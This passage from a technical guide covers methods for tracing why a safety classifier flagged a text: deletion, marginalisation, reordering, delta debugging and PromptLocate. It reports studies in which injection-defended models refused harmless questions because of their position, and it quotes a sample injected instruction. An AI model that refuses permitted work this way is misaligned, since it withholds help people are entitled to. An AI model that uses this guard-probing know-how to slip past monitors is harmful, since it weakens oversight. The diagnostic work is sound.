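The result also depends on the language model that fills the gap. When Kim and colleagues gave BERT extra training on film reviews but kept the same classifier, the importance of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321. Similarly, a language model trained on a lot of programming text will fill gaps in a flagged programming question with different words from one trained mostly on news.

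### Predictable words get almost no importance

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which includes the original word. Suppose that the language model gives the original word a probability of q, and let m be the average score with the other candidates. Subtracting probabilities gives

a = f(x) − [q · f(x) + (1 − q) · m] = (1 − q) · (f(x) − m)

The effect of the word is f(x) − m, but the method multiplies it by 1 − q. Suppose the score is 0.95 with the word and 0.05 with anything else, so the flag depends entirely on this word. If the rest of the sentence makes the word easy to guess and q is 0.98, the average is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932. The importance is then 0.018, when it should be 0.90. Using log-odds doesn't fix this, because the importance is still 0.33 instead of 5.89.

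Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) give the example of "hot air balloons" in *Double Trouble*. With one of the three words hidden, BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, "air" with 0.9877 and "balloons" with 0.9628. All three words get an importance near zero, even with random weights in the classifier's last layer, so these scores can't explain the classifier's decision.

Such words are common. In the three datasets that Pham and colleagues used, BERT's first guess was the original word 49%, 59% and 65% of the time. When it was right, its average probability was between 0.81 and 0.86, which limits the importance of a typical word of this kind to about 0.19. The share was highest in the dataset with the longest texts, as expected, since more context makes a word easier to guess. Stronger language models also guess better, so replacing BERT with a current model would make this problem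 worse, even though the sampled texts would read more naturally.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the question being asked. Harbecke and Alt describe the result as the value of the information that a word adds, which is small if the word is easy to guess. But someone tracing a flag wants to know what the classifier reacted to, and it can react strongly to a word that is easy to guess.

The obvious repair is to leave the original word out of the sum and rescale the other probabilities, which brings the importance in the numerical example back to 0.90. Pham and colleagues object that the remaining candidates then have almost no probability, so the edited text is implausible, which the method was supposed to avoid. This objection seems stronger for some words than others. The most likely alternative to "hot" is "compressed", with probability 0.0001. The most likely alternative to "air" is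 "water", and "hot water balloons" is odd but readable. It seems reasonable to leave the original word out and then read the samples. Harbecke and Alt also propose measuring the standard deviation of the score over the candidates. It is 0.126 in the numerical example, which is at least evidence that something in that position matters.

### Testing marginalisation against plain deletion

Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalisation explained film-review classifiers better than substituting the padding token or the unknown-word token, but their comparison left out plain deletion. Pham and colleagues compared input marginalisation with deletion on BERT classifiers for three tasks: rating film reviews (SST-2, about 20 tokens per text), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI, about 24 tokens), and judging answers to questions about a passage (MultiRC, about 299 tokens).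 They used six metrics, though not every metric on every task.

Two of the metrics work like comprehensiveness. Both remove words in order of importance, starting with the most important, until 20% are gone, and average the score along the way. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a lower average is better. One metric deletes the words, and the other uses BERT to replace them.

| Task and method | Metric that deletes words | Metric that replaces words using BERT |
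|---|---|---|
| SST-2, deletion | 0.4241 | 0.5065 |
| SST-2, input marginalisation | 0.4732 | 0.4922 |
| e-SNLI, deletion | 0.2506 | 0.3328 |
| e-SNLI, input marginalisation | 0.3912 | 0.2816 |

Each method wins on the metric that uses its own operator. Kim and colleagues had used only the BERT version, which favours their method. Each method wins this way because the test is nearly circular. A ranking by deletion puts first the words whose deletion lowers the score most, including those whose deletion merely confuses the classifier, and a metric that deletes the same words then measures much the same thing. Pham and colleagues argue that the bias extends in principle to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A finding that deleting three words clears a flag still stands despite this bias. But such results are weak evidence that deletion is better than another method, and judging that claim requires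 knowing which operator the test used.

Two other metrics avoid this by retraining. The remove-and-retrain test removes the top-ranked words from every training and test text, trains new classifiers on what is left, and measures their accuracy. Texts with gaps are no longer unfamiliar inputs for these classifiers, so if accuracy still drops, the missing words carried information about the label. Pham and colleagues trained five classifiers for each condition on SST-2, where the average accuracy on complete texts was 92.62%.

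Deletion and marginalisation both clearly beat random choice. After the top 10% of words were removed, accuracy fell to 74.59% for deletion and 76.22% for marginalisation, compared with 89.22% when the removed words were random. Lower accuracy is better here, so deletion did slightly better than marginalisation (p = 0.037). With 20% or 30% removed, and in all three comparisons where BERT filled the gaps, the difference could have been chance. One result at that level out of six is weak evidence that deletion is better, because six independent tests would produce at least one about a fifth of the time even if there were no real difference.

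The retraining test shows which words are informative about the label, but the original classifier may have relied on other words when it flagged the text. Retraining is also impractical for a large guard model or one available only through a hosted service.

On the fifth metric, agreement with words that people had highlighted, deletion did better than marginalisation on all three tasks. The gap was widest on the long MultiRC texts, where deletion's F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) was 0.232, compared with 0.093 for marginalisation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this metric measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. To test faithfulness, the sixth metric, the researchers randomised the classifier's last layer and checked whether the importance scores changed, as they should. On SST-2, 71% of deletion's scores changed sign, compared with 62% of marginalisation's.

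Why did the more natural texts not help? Pham and colleagues suggest that there was little to repair, since the classifiers coped well with one missing word. These are the percentage points of accuracy lost on each task:

| Edit | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One word replaced using BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| About half the words deleted | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

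The last row uses the altered copies that LIME generates. On MultiRC, which asks true-or-false questions, accuracy was only 69.10% on complete texts and fell by 17.85 points to about 51%. Using BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's copies did improve the results of LIME's ranking in all nine retraining comparisons, by between 0.1 and 6.6 points, but the ranking did not agree better with people's highlights.

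So careful replacement seems worth the extra work when many words are removed at once, but not when only one is. Hase and colleagues prefer realistic edits for more general reasons, but these experiments showed no benefit for single words. The experiments all used BERT classifiers in 2021, and none of those classifiers judged safety. Anyone who relies on deletion with a current safety classifier can repeat the accuracy check by deleting one random word from each of a few hundred labeled texts.

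### Single-token removal on safety scores

Two recent methods apply the same idea to harmful responses and refusals. In *SafeLLM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted to find the token most responsible for a harmful response so that they could make the model forget how to produce it. They define a token's impact as the drop in a toxicity score when the token is removed from the response, which is the leave-one-out formula. But their algorithm selects the token using a different quantity, based on how strongly the model's internal layers promoted it, so the method's success is weak evidence of how well leave-one-out would have done.

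Their toxicity score is a weighted average of an external classifier's score and the model's own judgement of whether the response is harmful. Opposite effects can cancel in a combined score like this. If removing a word lowers one component by 0.4 and raises the other by 0.4, equal weights give the word an importance of zero, even though it affects both. Recording the components separately avoids this.

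Liu and colleagues looked for words in a prompt that make a reasoning model refuse. They used prompts that the model had refused, replaced one token at a time with a neutral mask token, and measured how much the probability of the refusal changed:

importance = | average over the refusal's tokens of (log P with the token masked − log P with the full prompt) |

They kept the text of the refusal fixed and measured the probability of each of its tokens. This requires no new generation, so a prompt of L tokens takes L + 1 passes through the model. They repeated the measurement with three amounts of chat template around the prompt and averaged the results. They measured a model's own refusal rather than a separate guard's flag, but the same procedure would work on a guard that writes a verdict.

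Two of their choices would need to change for that purpose. First, taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a word that discourages refusal can rank as high as one that causes it. In the invented classifier, ranking by absolute change in log-odds would put "Python" first, although it is the only word that makes the text look safer. Second, they kept the model's reasoning fixed and measured only the final answer. This removes the noise of sampling new reasoning each time, but it misses any effect a word has by changing the reasoning. If the fixed reasoning already includes the conclusion that the request is dangerous, masking the word that led to that conclusion may hardly change the answer.

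The evidence that masking found the right words is indirect. Liu and colleagues had another model write harmless prompts around the top-ranked words, then trained the reasoning model on those prompts to teach it that the words can be innocent. On 300 harmless test prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way refused 28.0%, compared with 48.7% after standard training. But when they picked the words at random, refusals still fell to 35.3%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right words. Picking words by attention weights gave 32.7%. Masking beat attention by 14 prompts out of 300, which could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring tokens one at a time may miss triggers that span several tokens.

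### Which operator to use

For single words, deletion is a sensible default because it works on any guard and needs only one run per word. The experiments above give little reason to use more runs. The few words whose deletion changes the score most are worth retesting by replacing each with two or three neutral synonyms. If deletion and replacement lower the score by similar amounts, the word itself is probably responsible. If only deletion lowers it, the classifier may be reacting to the word's meaning, which the synonyms preserve, or to the sentence being broken by the deletion.

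Deletion also works for whole sentences, since the remaining text usually still reads coherently. Conversation turns are harder to delete because removing a question leaves its reply with nothing to answer. Replacing the turn with a bland message from the same speaker keeps the exchange in order.

When an edit removes many scattered words, filling the gaps with a language model is better. Ten candidates per gap may be enough, since BERT's top ten covered between 81% and 92% of the probability in the three datasets Pham and colleagues used. The candidates should not include the original word. Someone should also read a sample of the filled texts, in case a filler is itself a trigger or makes a doubtful text look harmless.

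Attention masking is useful when the layout has to stay intact, as in program code or a table, and the investigator can run the model locally. Mask tokens and zero vectors are mainly useful for comparing results with older work on encoders. If a guard wasn't trained with them, it is hard to tell how much of the change in score comes from removing the word and how much from the unfamiliar replacement.

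## Changing the order and position of the text

Reordering the text keeps every word, so a change in the classifier's score comes from the arrangement and not from missing words, as it could after a deletion. Suppose a customer pastes a long error log into a support chat and ends with "Ignore the warnings above and just tell me what to install". A safety classifier flags the message, and deleting the last sentence clears the flag. The classifier may react to that wording anywhere, or only to an instruction that follows a block of pasted text, where attackers often put theirs. Moving the sentence to the top can separate these explanations, because the wording stays the same but no longer follows the log.

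### Moving, swapping and shuffling

The first edit moves the suspected sentence to the start, middle and end of the input while the rest of the text keeps its order. If the classifier's score is about the same in all three places, the sentence's position matters little, but if the score is high in only one, position contributes. Making the same moves with an unsuspicious sentence of similar length provides a useful comparison. If the score changes just as much, the effect is probably not specific to the suspected sentence.

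The second edit swaps neighbouring sentences or turns. A text of n sentences has n − 1 neighbouring pairs, so the 60-sentence conversation in the earlier example needs 59 edited copies. If one swap changes the score and the others don't, the classifier probably uses the order of those two sentences. In a conversation, each user message should move with its reply so that an answer doesn't end up before its question. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) swaps neighbouring question-and-answer pairs in this way.

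The third edit shuffles the words within a sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the vocabulary. Shuffling blocks of three words, then blocks of two, then single words roughly shows how much the classifier depends on local word order. If the score falls only when single words are shuffled, a two-word phrase may be responsible.

### Averaging over shuffles

The twelve-word question about the Python process has 479,001,600 possible orders, and one unlucky shuffle can mislead. It is better to average over m random ones:

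D = f(x) − (1/m) Σ f(π_j(x)), with j running from 1 to m

Here π_j(x) is the j-th shuffled copy, and f is preferably the log-odds. D is positive if the original order raised the score and negative if it lowered it. The standard error of the mean shuffled score is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. The share of shuffled copies that are still flagged is also worth recording.

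The invented classifier checks only whether four words are present, so z is 2 and the score is 0.881 whatever order the words are in. D is therefore exactly zero. Researchers call this kind of classifier a bag-of-words model.

We can change one rule so that "Python" subtracts 2 points only if it is among the first six words. It is the sixth word of the question, so z is still 2. Leave-one-out also gives the same thirteen scores as before, because deleting another word never moves "Python" later in the text. But a random shuffle puts "Python" in the second half of the text half the time, and then z rises to 4. The mean over many shuffles is 3, so D is −1. With 20 shuffles the standard error is about 0.22, which is small enough to detect the effect.

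### Harmless questions in second place

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether position alone can make a model refuse harmless text. They studied Llama 3 and Mistral models fine-tuned with StruQ or SecAlign, two methods that train a model to resist injected instructions. They joined two randomly paired questions from the same test collection into one prompt and evaluated each answer separately. The questions came from GPQA (100 expert-level science questions), MMLU (1,204 questions on 57 subjects) and AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems).

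These are the refusal rates in percent for the first and second question:

| Model | GPQA, first | GPQA, second | MMLU, first | MMLU, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 14.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 4.0 | 50.0 | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 14.0 | 34.0 | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 6.0 | 74.0 | 1.1 | 89.6 |

On AIME, refusals rose from zero to between 13.3% and 40.0%, but 30 problems make only 15 pairs, so 40% is six refusals. According to the paper, the main results for the models without these defenses come from questions asked one at a time, which makes them a poor comparison. A further test gave the original Mistral model and its StruQ version the same 173 prompts of five MMLU questions each. The original model answered at a steady rate in every position, while the StruQ version answered much less often from the second question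 on.

The effect is large, but "refusal" overstates what was measured. Li and colleagues counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer, so a model that answered the first question and stopped was counted as refusing the second. The prompt format may also explain part of the Llama result. The Llama prompts put the second question in a separate "input" field, and StruQ trains models to give instructions priority over data, so ignoring a question there may be close to the intended behavior. But the Mistral prompts put both questions in the same instruction block, and the gap was still large.

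These results all concern language models that answer questions. The paper also tested separate guards, including Prompt Guard 2, but only for their reaction to trigger words. To test whether position affects a guard's score, one can join two harmless texts, A and B, and score both AB and BA, so that each text appears in both positions.

Language models asked to find harmful sentences showed a position effect in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models numbered lists of sentences, a quarter of them harmful, and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. They placed the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of a 1,500-token prompt. The models generally found them most reliably at the beginning and least reliably at the end, though Mistral did slightly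 better in the middle than at the beginning on two of the three datasets. The lists were random collections of unconnected sentences, and the models had to pick out sentences rather than judge the whole text. Still, the two studies together give no reason to assume that later text is always more likely to be flagged, so the direction of the effect has to be measured on the classifier that flagged the text.

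### Classifiers that hardly noticed word order

Before guard models became common, several groups shuffled words to find out whether classifiers used grammar at all. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT classifiers on six yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. They took examples that a classifier had labelled correctly, with equal numbers of both labels, shuffled one sentence in each and averaged over ten shuffles. A classifier that guessed would still be right half the time, so they defined word-order sensitivity as

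s = (100 − p)/(100 − 50)

where p is the percentage of correct labels after shuffling. A value of 0 means that shuffling changed no labels, and 1 means that accuracy fell to chance.

On five of the six tasks, between 75% and 90% of the correct labels stayed the same after shuffling. For film reviews, p was 84.04%, a sensitivity of 0.32, and shuffling blocks of three words instead of single words raised p to 90.56%. The exception was CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where p fell to 50.69%, a sensitivity of 0.99. So the same kind of network can ignore word order or rely on it, depending on the task it was trained on.

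To find what the classifiers used instead, Pham and colleagues took film reviews that kept their correct label in five different shuffles and used LIME to find the most important word in each. Whenever that word was in a dictionary of positive words, the label was positive, and when it was in the negative list, the label was negative 94.4% of the time. They estimated that a single word was enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the reviews. A safety classifier that relies on trigger words would presumably behave the same way.

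Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They shuffled the words in each pair of sentences 100 times, leaving no word in its original place. RoBERTa's accuracy on the normal sentences in one collection was 90.6%, yet it labelled at least one shuffle correctly for 98.7% of the examples. But a classifier guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries, so someone diagnosing a flag should report the average over shuffles, not the most convenient one.

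In that study, RoBERTa labelled 70.7% of the shuffles correctly when it had been right about the unshuffled sentences, and 38.3% when it had been wrong. A pure bag-of-words model would score 100% and 0%, so RoBERTa did use word order to some extent. It was also highly confident on the shuffles it got right, so it was probably not guessing. Two human experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs, all of which RoBERTa had labelled correctly, and got 58.1% and 37.8% right.

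Sinha and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled text. The share of examples with at least one shuffled version that the model still classified correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal text. Training can therefore make these networks more sensitive to word order, so the BERT-era figures can't be assumed to hold for a current guard.

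Newer experiments with large language models give mixed evidence on how much word order matters. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that shuffling the input changed the performance of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, usually more for longer inputs. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave reasoning models a chain of reasoning with all its words shuffled and asked for the answer. The models still scored between 62% and 90% on a mathematics competition, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the originals. Neither study shuffled the input of a dedicated guard model, so anyone using Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard would need to measure its sensitivity to word order case by case.

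How a probe combines activations also matters. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compared averaged activations before and after shuffling. For BERT, the cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction) fell from 0.890 when blocks of eight words were shuffled to 0.724 when single words were shuffled. The similarities for GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed less. A probe that averages over tokens may therefore miss differences in order that the underlying model registers.

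### If the score stays the same

If D is near zero and the shuffled scores vary little, the classifier's verdict doesn't depend on the original word order. That counts against explanations that require an exact phrase or a grammatical relation. But shuffling within one sentence doesn't test whether the sentence's position in the text matters, and it doesn't show which of its words matter, because every shuffle keeps both "kill" and "terminate".

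An unchanged score also doesn't prove that the classifier works like a word list, because the classifier may recover the original order from the words. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a model to put shuffled sentences back in order. It succeeded 94.8% of the time on sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can be the thrower, but 50.6% of the time on sentences like "Sam beats John". RoBERTa's predictions tended to survive shuffling when the original order was easy to recover, although the interval around the estimated effect just included zero. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could restore sentences even when the letters inside every word were scrambled.

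Swapping two nouns is a more precise test because the result is a normal sentence with a different meaning. If "The cat scratched the child" and "The child scratched the cat" get the same score, the classifier is probably not using who did what to whom. Pham and colleagues also tried this, and between 86% and 98% of the labels stayed the same on the five tasks other than grammar. Some of those labels should have stayed the same, because a film review can still be positive after two nouns are swapped.

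Because D is an average, it can also be zero when the order matters a great deal. This happens if half the shuffles raise the log-odds by 3 and the other half lower them by 3. Reporting the spread alongside the mean makes these changes visible.

### Unintended changes

A changed score shows that the arrangement matters, but reordering usually changes several things at once. Shuffling words can change what a negation applies to, as when "Do not delete the log, delete the cache" becomes "Do not delete the cache, delete the log". Swapping sentences can change what a pronoun refers to. In "My neighbours keep bees. I smoke them out every autumn", "them" means the bees, but with the sentences reversed it could mean the neighbours. A higher score after that swap might be appropriate because the meaning has changed.

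Reordering can also make longer conversations incoherent. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) keeps the parts of a task in logical order because a random order can, for example, put an instruction to modify a variable before the variable's definition. Someone should read each reordered text before scoring it and discard any whose meaning has changed or that no longer makes sense, unless the purpose is to destroy the grammar.

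Moving one span also gives other spans new neighbours. If sentence B moves to the end of A B C D, then A stands next to C, and C and D move forward. Any of these changes could affect the score or push text into a different input window. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding a single harmless, irrelevant document could change the verdicts of guard models. Earlier turns can matter too. In *AMEL* (2026), GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments in all ten repetitions, but accepted them in all ten after a history of mostly negative turns. These were the most extreme cases for that model. The average shift for Claude Opus 4.6 was only 0.041.

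Shuffled sentences also differ from most of a classifier's training text. The score may fall because shuffling broke up the phrase that triggered the classifier, or because the classifier handles garbled text badly. It may rise because the classifier treats garbled text as an attempt to hide something. Shuffling a few harmless, unflagged sentences of similar length shows how much disorder alone changes the score.

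Even edits that preserve the meaning can change a verdict when the score is near the threshold. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that paraphrasing changed the label 83% of the time for texts that the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had scored between 0.25 and 0.75, and 0.25% of the time for texts it had confidently scored as safe. So if a text scores 0.55 and loses its flag after its sentences are swapped, their order may have had little effect. Scoring a few paraphrases that keep the original order shows how much the score moves without reordering.

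## Searching for the smallest span that keeps or clears the flag

In the question about the Python process, deleting one word at a time ranked "ignores" highest and gave "kill" and "terminate" scores of zero, even though either one is enough to trigger the invented classifier. To find such words, an investigator has to remove or keep several words at once. Even a twelve-word text has 4,096 subsets, so the investigator has to choose which ones to score.

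### Two searches with different answers

The smallest sufficient set is the fewest words that the classifier still flags when everything else is gone. The smallest flip set is the fewest words whose removal clears the flag. They can differ in size as well as content, as a comparison with another invented classifier shows. This one has two trigger words and needs both of them:

z = −2 + 4ab

Here a and b are each 1 if its trigger word is present and 0 if it is absent. The score is 0.881 (z = 2) with both words and 0.119 (z = −2) with one or neither.

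| | Either word is enough ("kill", "terminate") | Both words are needed (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set | "kill", or "terminate" | a and b together |
| Smallest flip set | "kill" and "terminate" together | a, or b |

If adding words could never lower the score, every flip set would contain at least one word from every sufficient set, because any sufficient set left intact after the deletion would keep the flag on. This is why a text with several independent triggers has small sufficient sets and a large flip set.

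### Smallest overall, or nothing left to drop

Software engineers have a similar problem when a browser crashes on a long web page and they have to find the part that causes the crash. In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) automated this search with a method called delta debugging. For a safety classifier, the flag takes the place of the crash.

Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a preprint of that paper, defines three standards for the result. For a text of n units and a candidate set of m units, they are:

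| Standard | Meaning | Runs needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | No smaller set from the text triggers the flag | Up to 2ⁿ |
| Local minimum | No subset of the candidate triggers the flag | 2ᵐ − 2 |
| 1-minimal | Dropping any single unit clears the flag | m |

A 1-minimal set can be larger than the smallest sufficient set. Suppose the word c is sufficient alone, and a and b are sufficient only together. A search that has narrowed the text to a and b cannot drop either word, so it stops without finding c. A 1-minimal set can even contain a smaller sufficient set. If a classifier gives low scores to text with an unmatched quotation mark, then "kill" in quotation marks may be 1-minimal. Removing either mark clears the flag, but removing both leaves "kill", which is still flagged.

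Most practical methods stop at 1-minimality. MacIver (2019) explains that almost all problems of this kind need an exponential search to solve perfectly, so programs make small simplifications to a known example until no further simplification works. *DD-CAM* (2026), which applies delta debugging to image classifiers, also stops at 1-minimality because finding the smallest set is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

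### Recursive halving

The simplest search is to split the text and scan each half, as Meta suggests for Prompt Guard, then repeat with whichever half the classifier flags, or with both if it flags both. If the classifier flags at least one half at every step, following one branch takes about 2 log₂ n runs for a text of n words, or about 20 for a 900-word conversation.

The method fails when the trigger needs words from both halves. With z = −2 + 4ab and one trigger word in each half, both halves score 0.119 and the whole text scores 0.881. Neither half is flagged, so the search can't continue in either. This shows only that each half needs something from the other, not that the flag was an accident. Moving the cut helps if the words are close together, but not if they are at opposite ends of the text.

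### Delta debugging

Zeller's algorithm, ddmin, begins like halving but has a way to continue when no part is sufficient:

1. Confirm that the classifier flags the full text and does not flag an empty one. Set the number of parts to 2.
2. Split the current text into that many parts of about equal size and score each part alone. If the classifier flags one, keep only that part, reset the number of parts to 2 and repeat this step.
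3. If it flags none of them, score the current text without each part in turn. If the flag survives one of these deletions, keep the shortened text, lower the number of parts by 1 (but not below 2) and return to step 2.
4. If neither step shortens the text, double the number of parts, up to one per unit, and return to step 2. Stop when every part is a single unit and none can go.

On the twelve-word question, ddmin needs four runs:

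| Words kept | z | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6, "How do I kill a Python" | 1 | 0.731 | Yes |
| 1 to 3, "How do I" | −2 | 0.119 | No |
| 4 to 6, "kill a Python" | 1 | 0.731 | Yes |
| 4, "kill" | 3 | 0.953 | Yes |

The search never tests words 7 to 12 alone, so it misses "terminate". Removing "kill" and searching again finds it. The remaining eleven words still score 0.881, and the new search takes seven runs to reach "terminate". A last run without either word scores 0.047, too low for a flag. The total is 13 runs, one more than the 12 deletions of leave-one-out, which found neither word.

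Suppose the classifier flags a text only if it contains both a and b, and these are words 4 and 11. ddmin first spends six runs scoring each half and then each quarter alone, and none of them is flagged. It then tries deletions, removing words 1 to 3 and then 7 to 9, and continues with smaller pieces. After 20 runs only a and b are left, if the program stores its results and never scores the same text twice.

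If a single unit causes the flag and every text containing it triggers the classifier, ddmin takes at most 2 log₂ n runs. The worst case is n² + 3n runs, or 812,700 for 900 words. Zeller reduced an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to one line in 57 runs. For a random million-character input that crashed another program, the first 494 runs cut it to 2,122 characters, but removing one more character took over 10,000 runs. It is therefore sensible to limit the number of runs in advance and accept whatever set the search has reached by then. For neural networks that analyse program code, *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021) reports averages of about 240 and 350 tests per input, depending on the task.

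Units of very different lengths make ddmin less efficient. *WDD* (2024) notes that earlier versions ignore the size of the elements they remove. When the units are sentences, it is better to balance the parts by word count than by sentence count. *WDD* also describes hierarchical versions that reduce the large units of a structured input before the small ones, like the usual progression from turns to sentences to words.

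The reduced text may also trigger the classifier for a different reason from the original. Zeller found this with crashes. When he counted any crash of one program as a success, the search ended with 2,121 characters, but when he required the crash to happen at the same place in the program, it ended with 6,749. With Llama Guard, which names the violated category, a run should count only if the category matches the original. For example, a fragment flagged for weapons doesn't explain why a question about medicines was flagged for self-harm.

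### Finding the words that clear the flag

The most reliable way to find the smallest flip set is an exhaustive search by size. The search deletes each unit on its own, then each pair, then each group of three, and stops at the first size where a deletion clears the flag. In the Python question, none of the 12 single deletions clears it, and of the 66 paired deletions, only "kill" with "terminate" does. This pair is the only minimal flip set, because if either word remains, z is at least −2 + 5 − 2 = 1 and the flag stays.

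The same procedure finds the smallest sufficient set if one scores the chosen units alone. Unlike any shortcut, it guarantees that no smaller set exists, but it soon requires too many classifier runs to be practical. A 60-sentence conversation has 34,220 groups of three sentences, and a 900-word one has over 121 million groups of three words. Ten turns have only 1,022 combinations, excluding the full text and the empty one, so testing them all is feasible with a small classifier. If the set must be an unbroken span, n units give n(n + 1)/2 candidates, or 78 for twelve words.

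ddmin can also look for a flip set if one reverses the test. Instead of scoring the candidate words alone, one scores the text without them and counts the run as a success if the classifier does not flag it. Zeller did this to find out which of 31 compiler settings prevented a crash. Seven tests identified one setting, and seven more identified another after he had taken the first off the list. In the Python question, a deletion clears the flag only if it includes words 4 and 11. The reversed search therefore follows the same path as the search for a and b, and finds "kill" and "terminate" in 20 runs.

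A greedy search is easier to program but can delete more words than necessary. At each step it deletes the word whose removal lowers the score most, until the flag clears. Here it starts with "ignores", the only word whose removal lowers the score at all. Most of the remaining words then tie. If the search breaks ties by text order, it unnecessarily deletes "How", "do", "I" and "kill" before deleting "terminate", which clears the flag after 57 runs in total. Restoring each deleted word in turn, and keeping it if the text stays unflagged, reverses the four unnecessary deletions in six more runs.

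### Sufficient Input Subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, designed a search that collects several separate reasons for one decision. It needs only the classifier's score and a threshold, and has three stages:

1. Starting with the full text, mask the word whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat until no words remain, and record the order.
2. Starting with an empty text, put words back in reverse order, so that the last word masked returns first. Stop when the score reaches the threshold. The restored words form a sufficient set.
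3. Mask that set in the original text and repeat the procedure on the other words. Stop when the remaining text falls below the threshold.

When the search masks words in the Python question by deleting them, it removes "Python" first, because this raises the score to 0.982. If ties again go by text order, it later removes "kill", since "terminate" alone can still trigger the flag. "Terminate" is the last word left, so it becomes the first sufficient set. The second search, run on the text without "terminate", finds "kill". With both words removed, the text scores below the threshold.

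Finding the first set this way takes n(n + 1)/2 runs for n words, which is 78 runs for twelve words and 405,450 for 900. The second set in the example takes another 66. Carter and colleagues note that the runs within one step can be done in parallel, which saves time but not computation. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, reduced the number of runs by masking several units at a time in an order taken from gradients. This faster method can return larger sets and requires access to the model's internals.

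The original method guarantees that each set is 1-minimal and that masking all the sets together changes the decision. Their union is therefore a flip set, but not always a minimal one. For z = −2 + 4ab, the search returns a and b together as one sufficient set, although masking either word alone would clear the flag.

The sets also never overlap, so the search can miss other sufficient sets. Suppose a and b together are sufficient, and so are a and c. Once the search has found and masked a and b, c alone is not sufficient, so the search misses the second pair. To look for such pairs, one can restore a, keep b masked and search again.

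Carter and colleagues compared their method with other rankings on neural networks that rated beer reviews. When LIME, a gradient method or single-word masking was limited to the same number of words, the selected words often failed to reach the threshold. When these methods could add words until they reached it, they needed significantly more. This supports backward selection for finding compact sufficient sets, but the comparison favours it because it searches directly for what the test measures. The networks also predate current guards, and masked words were replaced with average word vectors, which a hosted guard would not accept.

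A sufficient set for one model may not work for another. In the later image experiments, a network classified 94.8% of images correctly from only 5% of their pixels, chosen by backward selection on that same network. A separately trained network with the same design classified 25.8% correctly from those pixels. Such fragments can also look meaningless to people. The search is worth repeating after a guard is updated, because the old trigger may no longer apply.

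### PromptLocate

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, review or other text that a language model will read. Detectors can flag the contaminated text but don't mark the planted instructions. PromptLocate looks for them in three steps.

It first splits each sentence wherever neighbouring words have sufficiently different embeddings (word vectors). The cut-off is a cosine similarity of 0, which worked best of five values on 556 separate examples. In one test, the segments averaged 10.8 words, compared with 17.9 for sentences. Of the segments that contained planted text, 72% contained nothing else, compared with 55% of the sentences that did.

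The next step is to search for planted instructions with a modified version of DataSentinel, which prompts a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the output, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. Jia and colleagues retrained the detector on 500 clean and 500 contaminated segments because the original was trained on complete texts.

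PromptLocate runs a binary search over prefixes of the text to find the smallest i for which the detector flags segments 1 to i together. It marks segment i, removes it and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text. Each round takes about log₂ n detector runs, plus one to check the remainder. Keeping the earlier segments gives the detector context and lets it detect an instruction split across segments.

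The search ends when the remainder is clean, so the segments it removes are a flip set. Applied word by word to the Python question, it finds "kill" in four runs and "terminate" in three. Including the two checks, it takes nine runs, fewer than half as many as the reversed ddmin needs. For z = −2 + 4ab, it returns only the later trigger word, because removing that word is enough to clear the flag.

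PromptLocate's last step looks for planted data, such as a sentence that the injected instruction tells the model to classify. The detector often misses this data because it contains no instruction. The step uses GPT-2, a small language model, to estimate how likely the later text is given the clean text before it, with and without the suspected segments in between. If the segments make the later text less likely, they were probably planted. This step assumes that planted data usually comes after the injected instruction and is off-topic, so it has no obvious use for other kinds of flag.

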